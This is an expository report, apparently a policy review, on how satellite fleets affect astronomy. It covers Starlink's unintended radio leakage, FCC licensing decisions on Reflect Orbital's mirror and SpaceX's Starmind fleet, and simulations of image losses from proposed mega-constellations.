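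Boresight avoidance deals with satellites one at a time, but the ITU's recommended limits apply to the total power a telescope receives from a whole fleet, averaged over 2,000 seconds. *SkyShare* (2026) criticises the method for never checking that total. Satellites outside the avoidance zone keep transmitting, and their stray signals can add up to harmful interference. More satellites would also mean more close passes. *SNIFFLES I* (Indermuehle and Lourenço, 2026) cites a forecast based on the fleets that SpaceX, OneWeb and Guowang have filed plans for. If all of those satellites flew, one would transmit into a radio telescope's main beam every few minutes, and astronomers could lose about 15% of their data in the affected bands.

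Starlink has enough spare satellites and flexible enough beams to switch off one satellite without cutting off customers. Nhan and colleagues warn that other networks may lack these, so their operators may not be able to copy SpaceX.

### Noise from the satellites' electronics

Any electrical circuit gives off some radio noise. On a satellite, this noise can come from power converters, computers or the electronics that control the solar array. It leaks from cables and the satellite's structure rather than from an antenna, so steering the beams doesn't redirect it.

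Di Vruno and colleagues looked for this leakage with LOFAR, a low-frequency telescope centred in the Netherlands. On 1 April 2022 they observed for an hour between 110 and 188 MHz, far below Starlink's downlink frequencies. Of the 68 Starlink satellites that crossed the telescope's view, 47 were giving off noise of their own. The team excluded a signal at 143.05 MHz, which was a French radar reflecting off the satellites. The broadband noise reached 10 janskys, and some narrow signals reached 500. (The jansky is radio astronomers' unit of signal strength, and the cosmic signals they study are typically a few janskys.)

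Di Vruno and colleagues also calculated how much each satellite in a fleet of 4,408 could leak before the fleet exceeded the ITU's recommended threshold for the radio astronomy band at 150.05–153 MHz. The satellites they observed were leaking roughly 10 to 500 times that much power. But the ITU wrote the threshold for emissions from transmitters, so it doesn't apply to leakage.

The second generation of Starlink satellites leaked more. *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (Bassa, Di Vruno and colleagues, 2024) reports another two hours of LOFAR observations, made on 19 July 2024. After correcting for distance, V2 Minis, which SpaceX had made fainter than the original Starlinks for optical telescopes, leaked on average 32 times as much power in the 150.05–153 MHz band as first-generation satellites. Direct-to-cell satellites leaked five times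 as much. Both types also orbited lower, which made their signals another 30 to 130% stronger at the telescope. Narrow signals at 125, 135 and 150 MHz had disappeared, but the increase in broadband noise far outweighed that improvement.

SpaceX couldn't have used the published measurements in designing the V2 Minis, because it launched the first of them in February 2023, a month before Di Vruno and colleagues submitted their results. But astronomers had already raised leakage from large fleets as a possible threat at the second Dark and Quiet Skies conference in 2021, though without measurements of Starlink.

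### The survey at the SKA-Low site

Grigg (2023), in *Detection of intended and unintended emissions from Starlink satellites*, had confirmed the leakage in Western Australia, at the site of SKA-Low. SKA-Low will be the low-frequency half of the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope, and Australian law keeps the area around it radio-quiet. Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski (2025), in *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy*, then reported a much larger survey from the same site. The Curtin University team used a prototype station that images the whole sky at once and has 256 antennas, the same number as a real SKA-Low station. Between June and October 2024, they recorded about 29 days of data at 24 frequencies and produced some 76 million images.

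The survey detected 1,806 Starlink satellites, or 28% of those in orbit when it ended, including 76% of the standard V2 Minis and 71% of the direct-to-cell satellites. At the worst frequencies, nearly 30% of images contained at least one satellite. A few of the detections were intentional transmissions, but most were broadband leakage. The share of satellites that leak must be higher than 28%, because the prototype was not sensitive enough to detect the older ones. Of the 68 satellites in the first LOFAR study, 55 were still in orbit, and the prototype detected none of them.

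SKA-Low is meant to detect faint hydrogen signals from when the first stars and galaxies formed. Grigg and colleagues cite an estimate that interference of a thousandth of a jansky could swamp such a measurement. They found an average of 93 janskys from Starlink leakage, nearly 100,000 times as much. Not all of that would end up in the final analysis, but they conclude that the leakage alone could prevent SKA-Low from detecting the signals.

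Leakage also occurs at higher frequencies. Indermuehle and Lourenço tracked satellites from four fleets with a 22-metre dish in New South Wales, in 4,629 observations between 1 and 26 GHz. They detected signals from three of the fleets at more than 300 frequencies, counting transmissions and their by-products as well as leakage. The table shows what the studies found in protected bands.

| Band | Status for radio astronomy | What astronomers detected | Study |
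|---|---|---|---|
| 73.0–74.6 MHz | Primary | Leakage from 13 Starlink satellites | Grigg and colleagues |
| 150.05–153 MHz | Primary | Leakage from 703 Starlink satellites | Grigg and colleagues |
| 322–328.6 MHz | Protected | Nothing, though the prototype is less sensitive here | Grigg and colleagues |
| 1,610.6–1,613.8 MHz | Primary | A satellite signal at 1,613.19 MHz | Indermuehle and Lourenço |
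| 2,690–2,700 MHz | All emissions prohibited | Leakage at 2,700 MHz, the band's upper edge, in 77% of observations of standard V2 Minis | Indermuehle and Lourenço |

### How SpaceX responded

SpaceX has discussed the leakage with astronomers, but the studies published so far don't report a fix. In 2023 its engineers suggested to the Curtin team that the noise came from the propulsion or flight electronics, because the satellites were climbing when the team detected them. The 2025 survey found the same kind of noise from satellites that had reached their operating altitude. Those satellites still fire their engines occasionally, but the noise was constant, so Grigg and colleagues consider the source unknown. The disappearance of the narrow signals from second-generation satellites may have been deliberate or a side effect of other changes.

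The industry shows signs of working on leakage. Indermuehle and Lourenço say that one operator, as part of an effort to understand and reduce it, confirmed some of their detections with its own measurements in a shielded test chamber. In its December 2025 slides, *Toward Keeping Skies Dark and Quiet*, SpaceX advises other operators to take leakage seriously. It lists its measures against brightness and says that boresight avoidance "works great", but it lists no measures that it has taken against leakage.

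### Whether any rule covers leakage

On Earth, makers of electronic equipment have to meet limits on radio noise before they can sell it, but no equivalent is compulsory in space. Satellite makers test for noise mainly to make sure a satellite doesn't interfere with itself or its rocket. Industry specialists told Di Vruno and colleagues informally that manufacturers usually set a lenient limit at most frequencies, because strict tests take longer. A satellite can therefore pass its tests and still be very noisy in a band that only astronomers use.

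The Radio Regulations define an emission as radiation from a transmitting station. Bassa et al. and Grigg et al. conclude that leakage falls outside the rules. Indermuehle and Lourenço disagree, at least for the bands allocated to radio astronomy. They point out that the regulations define a station to include its accessory equipment, and that another article requires governments to prevent harmful interference from "electrical apparatus or installations of any kind". They acknowledge that other readings are legitimate and that ITU study groups are still debating the question.

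Even if their reading prevailed, a regulator would have trouble applying it. According to Indermuehle and Lourenço, there is no definition of leakage, no agreed way to measure it from a satellite in orbit, no numerical limits, and no means of enforcement. The ITU relies on governments to coordinate with each other and can't punish an operator directly.

Indermuehle and colleagues have proposed numerical limits for each satellite. For a future fleet of 300,000, they calculate that the leakage and by-products they measured would have to fall by a factor of 100 to about 30 million to protect single radio telescopes. The requirement is much easier to meet for networks of telescopes that measure the Earth's rotation, because they are less sensitive to narrow-band leakage.

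### How much the rules explain

Beam avoidance became routine where radio astronomy had a legal allocation next to Starlink's downlink, SpaceX's licences depended on an agreement with the NSF, and engineers had a workable remedy. Leakage had no agreed limit, and engineers had no known source to fix. This fits the idea that cooperation works best when binding rules support it, but the two cases also differed in other important ways.

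Beam avoidance lets SpaceX serve people near observatories who would otherwise have no service, whereas reducing leakage would bring it no new customers. These people often live in the remote areas where satellite internet is most useful. SpaceX says in *Protecting Radio Astronomy Through Real-Time Coordination* that it is working with NRAO to bring the method to the National Radio Quiet Zone so that residents can have reliable internet. Public money also helped, since the NSF funded NRAO's share of the work.

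Leakage is also harder to fix than interference from intended transmissions. SpaceX can use software to change how its satellites aim their beams, even on those already in orbit. To stop leakage, it may have to find the component responsible and redesign it, and the satellites it has already launched might keep leaking until they leave orbit. So the absence of a rule doesn't necessarily explain the lack of progress on leakage.

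The treaty does cover the by-products of direct-to-cell transmissions, which helps to separate these explanations. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) allows SpaceX to transmit to phones outside the United States at 2,620–2,690 MHz. Its transmitters also produce weaker signals at multiples of their frequency, and Indermuehle and Lourenço detected them up to the fourth multiple, near 10.5 GHz. According to Indermuehle and colleagues, the signal at 5,240 MHz already exceeds the interference threshold for telescope networks that measure the Earth's rotation across 68% of the sky and time they studied. Satellite navigation depends on those measurements. But radio astronomy has no allocation at that frequency, and the treaty's limits on such by-products apply to each transmitter separately, not to a fleet. A general rule about this type of emission has therefore not been enough to protect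 astronomers.

Astronomers at LOFAR also deal with radio noise from nearby equipment on the ground. They persuade neighbours to mend electric fences, replace LED lights and switch off security cameras, and they have negotiated strict noise limits with nearby wind and solar farms. Most of this cooperation is voluntary. If an owner refuses, the observatory can complain to the national regulator. Bassa and colleagues say this generally works only when the equipment exceeds an official noise standard, and they know of no such standard for satellites.

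## What regulators required, and what they declined to require

No American agency is responsible for limiting how bright a satellite looks from the ground. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration licenses satellites that photograph the Earth, and the FCC licenses radio transmitters. Nearly every satellite needs a radio, if only to receive commands, so nearly every American operator has to apply to the FCC. The FCC publishes each application and invites objections, and astronomers therefore took their complaints about reflected light there.

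Congress has legislated on the visibility of objects in orbit only for advertising. It barred the government from licensing the launch of "obtrusive space advertising", meaning advertising that people can recognise from the ground without a telescope. The ban doesn't cover an equally bright satellite that carries no advertising.

The FCC had widened its own role before. In 2004 it began requiring every applicant to explain how it would avoid creating orbital debris, a subject far from the radio interference the agency was set up to prevent. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2026) for Reflect Orbital's first mirror satellite repeats the reasoning that debris can make satellite services costlier and less reliable, and that Congress told the agency to encourage "the larger and more effective use of radio". Reflected light is harder to connect to that goal, because a satellite's brightness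 doesn't affect how well it transmits.

### How a licence condition works

Reflect Orbital's case illustrates the procedure. In July 2025 the company applied to fly a single satellite, Earendil-1, which would unfold a mirror to direct sunlight at chosen places on the ground at night. The FCC's Space Bureau, the staff office that handles satellites, opened the application to comment in February 2026. More than 1,800 individuals commented, about two-thirds of them apparently using campaigners' templates. The AAS filed a petition to deny, a formal objection that requires a sworn statement. Astronomical societies in Argentina and Spain also tried to file petitions but lacked the right paperwork, so the bureau treated their filings as informal objections. Reflect Orbital replied to the objectors, both sides met FCC staff, and the bureau granted the licence on 9 July. An applicant that dislikes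 the conditions has 30 days to turn the licence down.

Some conditions are precise. Reflect Orbital must stop transmitting immediately if it receives notice that it is causing harmful interference to other authorised radio users. It had to post a bond by 10 August 2026, and it will lose the licence if Earendil-1 isn't operating by 9 July 2032. In its January 2026 order for Starlink, the FCC let SpaceX exceed certain power limits within the United States, but said it would revoke that permission if SpaceX caused interference and didn't resolve it.

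Other duties come from what the applicant tells the FCC. Both orders contain a standard clause requiring the company to operate according to the "specifications and commitments" it gave the agency, so a voluntary promise can become enforceable. In 2023, the satellite broadcaster DISH agreed to pay a $150,000 penalty because it had told the FCC it would retire an old satellite about 300 kilometres above its working orbit but left it only about 120 kilometres above. The FCC could enforce DISH's plan because the plan specified a distance, but a promise to coordinate with astronomers gives the agency much less to check.

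### From no condition to the 2022 licence

The first Starlink licence, from 2018, contained a condition on radio astronomy but none on reflected light. In April 2020 SpaceX asked to fly about 2,800 of the satellites at around 550 kilometres instead of above 1,000. Viasat, a rival satellite internet provider, urged the FCC to carry out an environmental review first, and gave light pollution as one of its reasons.

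Viasat relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The FCC's rules exempted nearly all its licences from such studies, but anyone could petition for a study by explaining in detail why a particular decision might have a significant effect.

The FCC approved the lower orbits in April 2021 and refused to do the environmental review. It set no limit on brightness, but said it would monitor SpaceX's progress on the measures the company had promised. Viasat sued. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Viasat was not entitled to bring the environmental claim, so the judges did not consider whether the FCC should have done a review.

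The first condition on reflected light came with SpaceX's second generation of satellites. In December 2022 the FCC approved 7,500 of the 30,000 satellites SpaceX had asked for and postponed a decision on the rest. It required SpaceX to work with the NSF towards an agreement on optical astronomy, and to report every year on whether they had reached one and what SpaceX had done to reduce its satellites' effects. The FCC set no brightness limit, and it again refused an environmental review.

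The D.C. Circuit decided the International Dark-Sky Association's appeal against that refusal in July 2024. It accepted that the association could sue on behalf of its members, although Viasat had failed to show that it could sue on its own behalf. The court then upheld the licence because it found that the FCC had acted reasonably under its own rules. It did not consider whether the satellites harmed astronomy or whether the judges themselves would have ordered a review.

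The FCC had assumed for the sake of argument that NEPA applied to satellites, and then found that the objections didn't justify a review. The court's decision therefore left open whether the law covers activities in space.

The decision also gave SpaceX's voluntary measures a legal value, since the FCC had cited them as a reason to refuse the review.

### The January 2026 grant

On 9 January 2026 the Space Bureau approved another 7,500 second-generation satellites, bringing the total to 15,000, and again postponed a decision on the rest. The approval allows SpaceX to fly them at 340 to 485 kilometres and to lower those already at 525 to 535 kilometres to between 475 and 485.

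The standard clause on commitments may oblige SpaceX to keep limiting reflected light with the mirror film, black paint and turning solar arrays it described to the FCC while seeking approval for these satellites. In its order for Reflect Orbital, the bureau treated that company's promise to work with astronomers as a term of its licence, which supports this reading. However, the FCC would first have to decide which of SpaceX's statements were commitments and which only described what the company hoped to achieve. SpaceX would probably resist, since it told the FCC in 2022 that the agency had no authority over brightness.

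### The FCC's legal argument

Six months later the Space Bureau took much the same view of its authority. Its decision on Earendil-1 starts from the Communications Act, which gives the FCC power over the transmission of energy, communications or signals by radio, and over equipment incidental to it. Earendil-1 uses radio to receive commands, including those that steer the mirror, and to send data to the ground. The bureau held that it could regulate the radio equipment and the debris plan, but that licensing a satellite's radio did not give it control over everything else the satellite does.

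The act also allows the FCC to grant a licence only if doing so serves the public interest, and the AAS argued that licensing a mirror to light up the night sky would not. The bureau replied that courts had repeatedly stopped the FCC from using the public interest to claim powers that Congress hadn't given it. It cited, among other cases, a 2005 decision in which the D.C. Circuit struck down an FCC rule on copy protection for digital television. The court held that the FCC's authority over television signals did not extend to the internal design of consumer electronics. The bureau also cited *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The FCC would risk losing in court if it stretched the act to cover sunlight.

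The bureau also said that new obligations for a whole industry should come from a public rulemaking, in which every affected company can take part. It said that imposing them on one applicant could treat similar companies differently and discourage investment.

Finally, the bureau said it would have granted the licence even if it had authority over the mirror. Earendil-1 is a single test satellite with a two-year licence. Federal law requires opponents of a new technology to show that it is against the public interest, and the bureau found that they hadn't shown this for one satellite. It declined to consider the much larger fleet that Reflect Orbital hopes to launch, because the company had not applied for it.

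The International Astronomical Union had asked for five conditions. It wanted Reflect Orbital to:

1. submit measurements of how the beam would scatter and brighten the sky
2. have a workable plan for controlling where the beam points
3. keep the beam at least 160 kilometres from listed observatories
4. have a plan for publishing a pointing schedule, to protect the eyes of people using telescopes
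5. continue to consult the NSF and the AAS

The bureau rejected all five as redundant, because Reflect Orbital had already promised to coordinate with NASA, the NSF and other astronomers. It did not require the company to seek an agreement with the NSF, as the FCC had required of SpaceX in 2022. The AAS complained that its talks with Reflect Orbital had not produced the information astronomers needed. The bureau answered that the talks were at an early stage and that imposing conditions would "prejudge the success of the discussions".

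The conditions were not really redundant, because Reflect Orbital could coordinate for a year without agreeing on any distance and still keep its promise to coordinate. With a 160-kilometre limit, astronomers could check whether a beam had come too close to an observatory, and the FCC could punish a company that broke the rule.

The bureau says Reflect Orbital's promise to protect optical astronomy is binding, but denies that the FCC could have required it. If the FCC tried to enforce the promise, the company could cite the bureau's own argument that licence conditions need a basis in the Communications Act. And if the FCC will enforce only what companies volunteer, they have a reason to promise as little as possible.

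### How the AAS replied

The AAS mainly argues that somebody has to consider the harm and that only the FCC is in a position to do so. After the Starmind decision in November, it said the FCC must take optical and infrared astronomy into account "in the absence of another licensing agency" that can. Randolph (2026), in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers*, came to a similar conclusion about the Reflect Orbital decision, which left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites.

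The AAS also objected that if one mirror lies outside the FCC's authority, so do the 50,000 that Reflect Orbital has in mind, according to the American Institute of Physics' policy news. The bureau had said it would judge any larger application on its merits, but its finding on jurisdiction did not depend on the number of satellites, so it still could not consider the light they reflect.

On the public interest, the AAS pointed out that the government paid for many of the telescopes. It said that approving satellites that damage their observations undermines decades of federal investment, and that innovation in space shouldn't come at the expense of research that also supports American innovation. It also described concrete injuries to its members, who use the night sky for work and pleasure. The D.C. Circuit had accepted that the Dark-Sky Association could sue, and the AAS cited that ruling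 to argue that it could object on the same basis. The bureau didn't decide whether it could, because it had already rejected the AAS's other arguments.

The AAS's point about the missing agency is a good reason for Congress to act, but it doesn't prove that Congress has already given the FCC the power. The debris rules are a better legal argument, because there the FCC treated a physical side effect of satellites as its concern without a specific instruction from Congress. The bureau would answer that debris threatens radio services and sunlight doesn't. That distinction is reasonable for a mirror, which has nothing to do with radio. It is less convincing for a Starlink satellite, because much of the reflected light comes from the antennas, which are radio equipment. The FCC already approves their design for other purposes.

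An objector must ask the FCC's commissioners to review the bureau's decision before going to court. *Loper Bright* could then help either side, because the judges would interpret the Communications Act for themselves. They would not have to accept the FCC's narrow view of its own powers any more than a broad one.

### One satellite, then up to a million

SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites to serve as orbital data centres, and the FCC (2026) invited comments on the plan soon afterwards. SpaceX (2026) answered its critics on 16 March, thanking the public, including astronomers, for their comments and arguing that computing in orbit would do much less environmental harm than building the same capacity on Earth. The AAS replied that most of SpaceX's current satellites are brighter than the magnitude 7 limit, and that a million satellites would do harm even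 at that limit.

The Space Bureau approved the fleet, now called Starmind, on 25 November in order DA 26-1273. According to *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026), the bureau held that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed". The bureau's fallback argument from July could not have supported this decision, because it depended on Earendil-1 being a single satellite on a short test. The AAS had warned that the jurisdictional argument would apply equally to a large fleet, and in less than five months the bureau applied it to one 20 times the size of the AAS's example.

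SpaceX has to operate at least one satellite by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and all of it by 2040. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most, because of the cost, the heat and the number of launches needed. He used to work at Viasat, which petitioned against the licence along with the AAS and Amazon.

Canales also reports that the bureau accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX wants to fly nearly all of them higher. The bureau postponed a decision on leaving dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun. So it was willing to restrict a project that the FCC's chairman had celebrated as historic where it believed it had the authority, but it did nothing about the satellites' light.

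### Fewer openings for objectors

The FCC has also made it harder to use environmental law against a satellite fleet. On 30 September 2026 it voted to exempt space activities from certain federal environmental rules (Jewett, 2026, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*). The vote took satellite licensing out of NEPA reviews (SatNews, 2026, *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews*). The FCC had proposed this in August 2025. Until then, it had felt obliged to answer objectors' environmental claims in case a court decided that NEPA applied. The Dark-Sky Association lost its case, but the threat of such cases gave the FCC a reason to record what SpaceX was doing about brightness.

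New licensing rules have also made very large applications cheaper. Reflect Orbital had to post a bond for one satellite in the summer of 2026, but Canales reports that SpaceX did not have to post one for a million, because the FCC no longer requires bonds from fleets that it licenses outside a "processing round", in which it considers competing applications together. The bond was meant to discourage companies from reserving radio frequencies for satellites they might never launch, so its removal affects astronomers only indirectly, by making it cheaper for companies to submit proposals that astronomers then have to respond to.

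The FCC is also working on rules for satellites that don't mainly provide communications. Its March 2026 proposal, *Spectrum Abundance for Weird Space Stuff*, would let them use frequencies set aside for space research. In the proposal, the FCC also said that its licences cover a satellite's transmitters and receivers, and the Space Bureau quoted that statement against the astronomers in July.

Congress could give the FCC or another agency explicit authority over reflected light, but the bill that has most concerned the American Astronomical Society (AAS) is about faster licensing. In a February 2026 letter on the SAT Streamlining Act, then a proposal, the AAS (2026) pointed to the NSF's agreements with SpaceX, Amazon and AST SpaceMobile, and warned of an outcome that could harm space science and other satellite operators, including American ones. Faster licensing could weaken the NSF's position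 even if the bill never mentioned astronomy, because agreements take time to negotiate and a company that already has its licence has less reason to finish one.

### Europe and the United Nations

The EU came closest to writing the astronomers' target of magnitude 7 into law, but the Parliament's and the member states' drafts of its Space Act both dropped it, and the act was still under negotiation in May 2026. If the limit were restored but applied only to European operators, it would not cover most of today's satellites, which belong to SpaceX, an American company.

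The scientific subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has agreed to discuss dark and quiet skies every year from 2025 to 2029, and has held two of the five discussions. The committee works by consensus, so the United States or China could block a recommendation, and governments would not have to follow one that passed. The talks may still produce shared wording for countries to copy into their own licences, as the IAU CPS has asked them to do.

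### Did regulation cause the voluntary fixes?

The dates rule out the simplest version of the claim that SpaceX dimmed its satellites only because the FCC made it do so. That claim, if true, would make the satellite record weak evidence for voluntary commitments.

| SpaceX's step | Date | Position at the FCC |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the NSF on radio astronomy | 2019 | The licence already required coordination |
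| DarkSat, the partly blackened satellite | January 2020 | No condition on brightness, and no application yet for the second generation |
| First sunshade | June 2020 | No condition, but two large applications pending |
| Second mirror film, black paint and turning arrays (described to the FCC) | 2022 | No condition, but the second-generation application pending |
| Agreement with the NSF on visible light | 2022 | The FCC required SpaceX to seek one |
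| Turning arrays on V2 Minis in service | From 2023 | A condition to coordinate and report, with most of the application undecided |

SpaceX developed all its main methods of dimming before the FCC imposed any condition on reflected light. The condition led to a written agreement and yearly reports, and SpaceX could have satisfied both with much less engineering. The condition did not require SpaceX to accept a loss of power or to redesign parts for higher temperatures. On the radio side, by contrast, the licence required coordination first, and the agreement followed. Boresight avoidance came later and went further than the rules required.

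Pending applications are a more plausible explanation, because a company can try to please a regulator before the regulator asks for anything. The timing of the sunshade fits this explanation well. SpaceX applied for lower orbits in April 2020, the same month it set out its aim of magnitude 7, and for 30,000 more satellites on 26 May. The first sunshade flew in June. SpaceX must have started designing it earlier, but it already knew it would need the FCC's approval for a much larger fleet.

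DarkSat is harder to explain this way. SpaceX was willing to test darker coatings by November 2019. It had already begun planning the larger fleet, since the FCC had sent SpaceX's proposals for 30,000 satellites to the ITU that October. But the FCC had never regulated a satellite's brightness, and no court had yet considered whether the FCC should review it. A public outcry and the chance to fix the problem cheaply seem to explain the test better than fear of a condition that didn't exist. Expected licensing trouble may have contributed, but only SpaceX's internal records could show how much.

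SpaceX kept turning its arrays after it received the 2022 licence, but it still needed approval for more satellites, so the later fixes are weaker evidence than they seem that it had motives beyond winning approval. The licence covered only a quarter of the satellites it wanted, and the FCC again left part of the application undecided in January 2026. From May 2020 until at least that date, SpaceX always had second-generation satellites waiting for approval. By approving the fleet in instalments, the FCC gave SpaceX a continuing reason to behave well, whether or not the FCC intended to.

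Other companies don't provide a clean comparison either. The Chinese fleets don't depend on FCC licences and are much brighter than Starlink's internet satellites, which fits the idea that the FCC's influence matters. But they also have different designs, and astronomers have had far less contact with their operators. OneWeb's satellites meet the limit on average, but that may be mostly because of their altitude.

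The FCC's decisions in 2026 allow a better test of voluntary commitments. A company seeking a licence now has good reason to believe that the agency will not refuse or delay it, or attach a brightness limit, because of reflected light. If SpaceX starts turning its arrays less often to save power, observatories such as MMT9 can detect the change.

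## Newer operators and the growth in satellite numbers

Astronomers negotiated the brightness limit mostly with SpaceX but meant it for every operator. Several newer companies have since promised to make their satellites fainter, or at least to keep their light away from telescopes. The table compares each operator's promises with what it has done. The brightness figures are averages that Mallama's group measured.

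| Operator | What it promised, and to whom | What it has done |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo | To the NSF in June 2025: reduce brightness and share precise positions | Added partly mirrored undersides; satellites average 1.9 times the limit |
| AST SpaceMobile | To the NSF in April 2025: reduce brightness and share accurate positions | Launched satellites that average 30 times the limit |
| Guowang and Qianfan (China) | No agreement with the NSF | Launched satellites that averaged 11 and 5.4 times the limit while still climbing |
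| Reflect Orbital | To the FCC in 2026: keep its beam off observatories and coordinate with NASA, the NSF and other astronomers | Held early talks with astronomers; has a licence for one test satellite |

In comments on Starcloud, which wants to fly 88,000 orbital data centres, the American Astronomical Society (AAS, 2026) noted that some operators signed their agreements with the NSF at the FCC's direction. The AAS was dismayed that the FCC set no such requirement for Reflect Orbital, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*.

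Of the newer operators, Amazon has come closest to the limit, but it is under pressure to launch quickly. In March 2026 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said Amazon would miss its next deployment target by roughly 1,000 satellites, a remark that appears in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). A redesign that slowed production would put Amazon further behind.

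AST's satellites are much harder to keep faint because they need large antennas to reach ordinary phones. Its prototype, BlueWalker 3, had a 64-square-metre antenna and reached magnitude 0.4, about 440 times as bright as the limit allows. Hainaut says AST is now deploying satellites with 223-square-metre antennas. SpaceX is also moving towards larger satellites. Hainaut cites a plan to build 5,000 of its V3 satellites a year, each roughly the size of a Boeing 737. Nobody had yet measured their brightness.

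The NSF has little influence over the Chinese operators, and China plans two further fleets, CTC-1 and CTC-2, with close to 100,000 satellites each.

### Satellites that have to be bright

Reflect Orbital can't darken its mirrors without ruining its product, as one objector, Eric Dahlstrom, told the FCC. It has promised instead to control where the light goes. According to the FCC's order, the company says it is working with astronomers on exclusion zones around research sites and is commissioning outside studies of its first satellite. It has also offered researchers data for their own studies. The order doesn't specify the size of the zones. The International Astronomical Union wanted 160 kilometres, which would have kept the column of lit air above the target within about 10 degrees of an observatory's horizon.

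Exclusion zones don't deal with the light that a mirror scatters outside its beam. Hainaut estimated the brightness of a mirror of about 3,000 square metres, which would collect 348 kilowatts of visible sunlight. He assumed that a tenth of this light would go into a beam 5 kilometres across and that the rest would scatter. The mirror would then look like a point of light about four times as bright as the full Moon to someone in the beam, and like a satellite of magnitude −4.3, close to Venus at its brightest, to someone far outside it.

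A mirror that scattered nine-tenths of the light would be performing poorly. Hainaut acknowledges that the fraction is hard to estimate but notes that the resulting beam is about as bright as the company advertises. If the mirror scattered only a tenth, the satellite would look one-ninth as bright from outside the beam, at about magnitude −1.9. That is still brighter than any star in the night sky and roughly 3,600 times as bright as the limit.

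Reflect Orbital hopes to have 5,000 mirrors in orbit by 2030 and 50,000 by 2035. Under Hainaut's assumption, the smaller fleet would brighten a dark sky by 20 to 30% and the larger one by 200 to 300%, even if no mirror pointed at an observatory. The best observing sites have less than 1% artificial light. If the mirrors scattered only a tenth of their light, the smaller fleet would still add roughly 3%. The company's first satellite could launch before the end of 2026, according to Randolph.

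### How many satellites astronomy can absorb

Hainaut works at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs the telescopes at Paranal. His 2026 study estimates what would happen if companies launched everything they have proposed. In February 2026 McDowell's public list contained 1,766,623 planned satellites in 33 large fleets, compared with about 14,000 satellites then in orbit. SpaceX's data centres accounted for a million of the planned satellites, and E-Space's Cinnamon fleet for more than 300,000. Other forecasts are far lower. *Impact of Satellite Constellations on Observations with the 80-cm Telescope* (2026) cites a projection, based on ITU filings, of about 100,000 launches to low orbit within a decade.

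Hainaut's method has three steps:

1. Spread each fleet's satellites over realistic orbits, and discard those below the horizon or in Earth's shadow.
2. Calculate how many trails would cross an average exposure.
3. Count a strip 5 arcseconds wide along each trail as lost, and add up the strips as a share of the image. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

The Paranal camera he used as an example has a field 360 arcseconds wide, so it loses 1/72 of the image to each trail. A million satellites would leave an average of 4.3 trails in a five-minute exposure pointing straight up, so the camera would lose about 6% of the image.

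Rubin needs a different rule because bright satellites cause ghost trails in its images. Hainaut counts an entire Rubin image as lost if it contains a single trail above the brightness threshold. The table gives his results for an hour and a half after sunset. The first figure in each range is for a telescope pointing straight up, and the second is for one pointing 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side.

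| Simulated fleet | Magnitude from 550 km | Share of image lost, Paranal camera | Share of image lost, Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,526 internet satellites | 7 | 0.1 to 0.6% | Not given |
| 1 million data centres | 7 | 6 to 16% | 1 to 3% |
| 1 million data centres | 6 | Not given | 39% to total loss |
| 3,000 satellites like AST's | 2 | 0.01 to 0.04% | 2 to 6% |
| 5,000 Reflect Orbital mirrors | −4.3 | 0.02 to 0.07% | 3 to 12% |
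| 50,000 Reflect Orbital mirrors | −4.3 | 0.2 to 0.7% | 31% to total loss |

The number of satellites matters most for the Paranal camera. With a million of them, it would lose about as much as it does to bad weather, typically 10%, even if every satellite met the limit. Brightness matters more for Rubin, whose losses would be small if all million satellites were at magnitude 7 but devastating if they were one magnitude brighter.

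The Rubin figures are rough. Ghost trails spread within a group of nine detectors, and Rubin has 21 such groups, so treating the whole image as lost is a worst case. But Hainaut assumed 15-second exposures, and the 30-second exposures that Rubin now uses would collect twice as many trails. He calculates that Rubin would lose 3% of its data with just 2,000 satellites of magnitude 6. Thousands of Starlink's V2 Minis are already about that bright from 550 kilometres, so Rubin's first survey data should show whether his rule is too pessimistic.

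Hainaut concludes from these simulations that the total should stay below about 100,000 satellites, all of them at magnitude 7 or fainter. He chose the ceiling to keep losses under 3%, which is roughly what ESO's large telescopes lose to equipment failures. The figure is cautious because it fits the worst-affected part of the sky, where the Paranal camera would lose 28% of its image to the million data centres. If losses grow in proportion to numbers, they would reach 3% there with about 107,000 satellites, but it would take about 500,000 to reach 3% straight overhead. The ceiling also depends on how much loss is considered acceptable.

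Mallama and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about a million satellites using measurements of objects already in orbit. They expect satellites could compromise nearly all images a few degrees wide for several hours each night, even with exposures of a few seconds. People looking up might notice satellites more than stars. Hainaut calculates that if the data centres were at magnitude 5, nearly 2,000 satellites brighter than magnitude 7 would be in the sky at once an hour after sunset, compared with a few thousand visible stars.

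### SpaceX's answer

SpaceX told the FCC in March 2026 that brightness mitigation was "a core design criterion" for its data-centre satellites, now called Starmind, and that it was aiming for a brightness of magnitude 7. Its engineers were testing ways to shade the satellites' bodies, radiators and solar arrays or turn them away from the ground. SpaceX had also begun talks with the NSF, NASA and the Rubin Observatory, this time before launching any of the satellites.

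But the target is looser than the astronomers' limit. SpaceX gives only the figure of magnitude 7, and its sample plan puts the satellites at 686 to 1,002 kilometres, where the astronomers set a stricter limit of 7.2 to 7.7. In the highest of those orbits, a magnitude 7 satellite would be 1.8 times as bright as the limit allows. The target also covers only "operational" brightness, which may exclude the climb to orbit.

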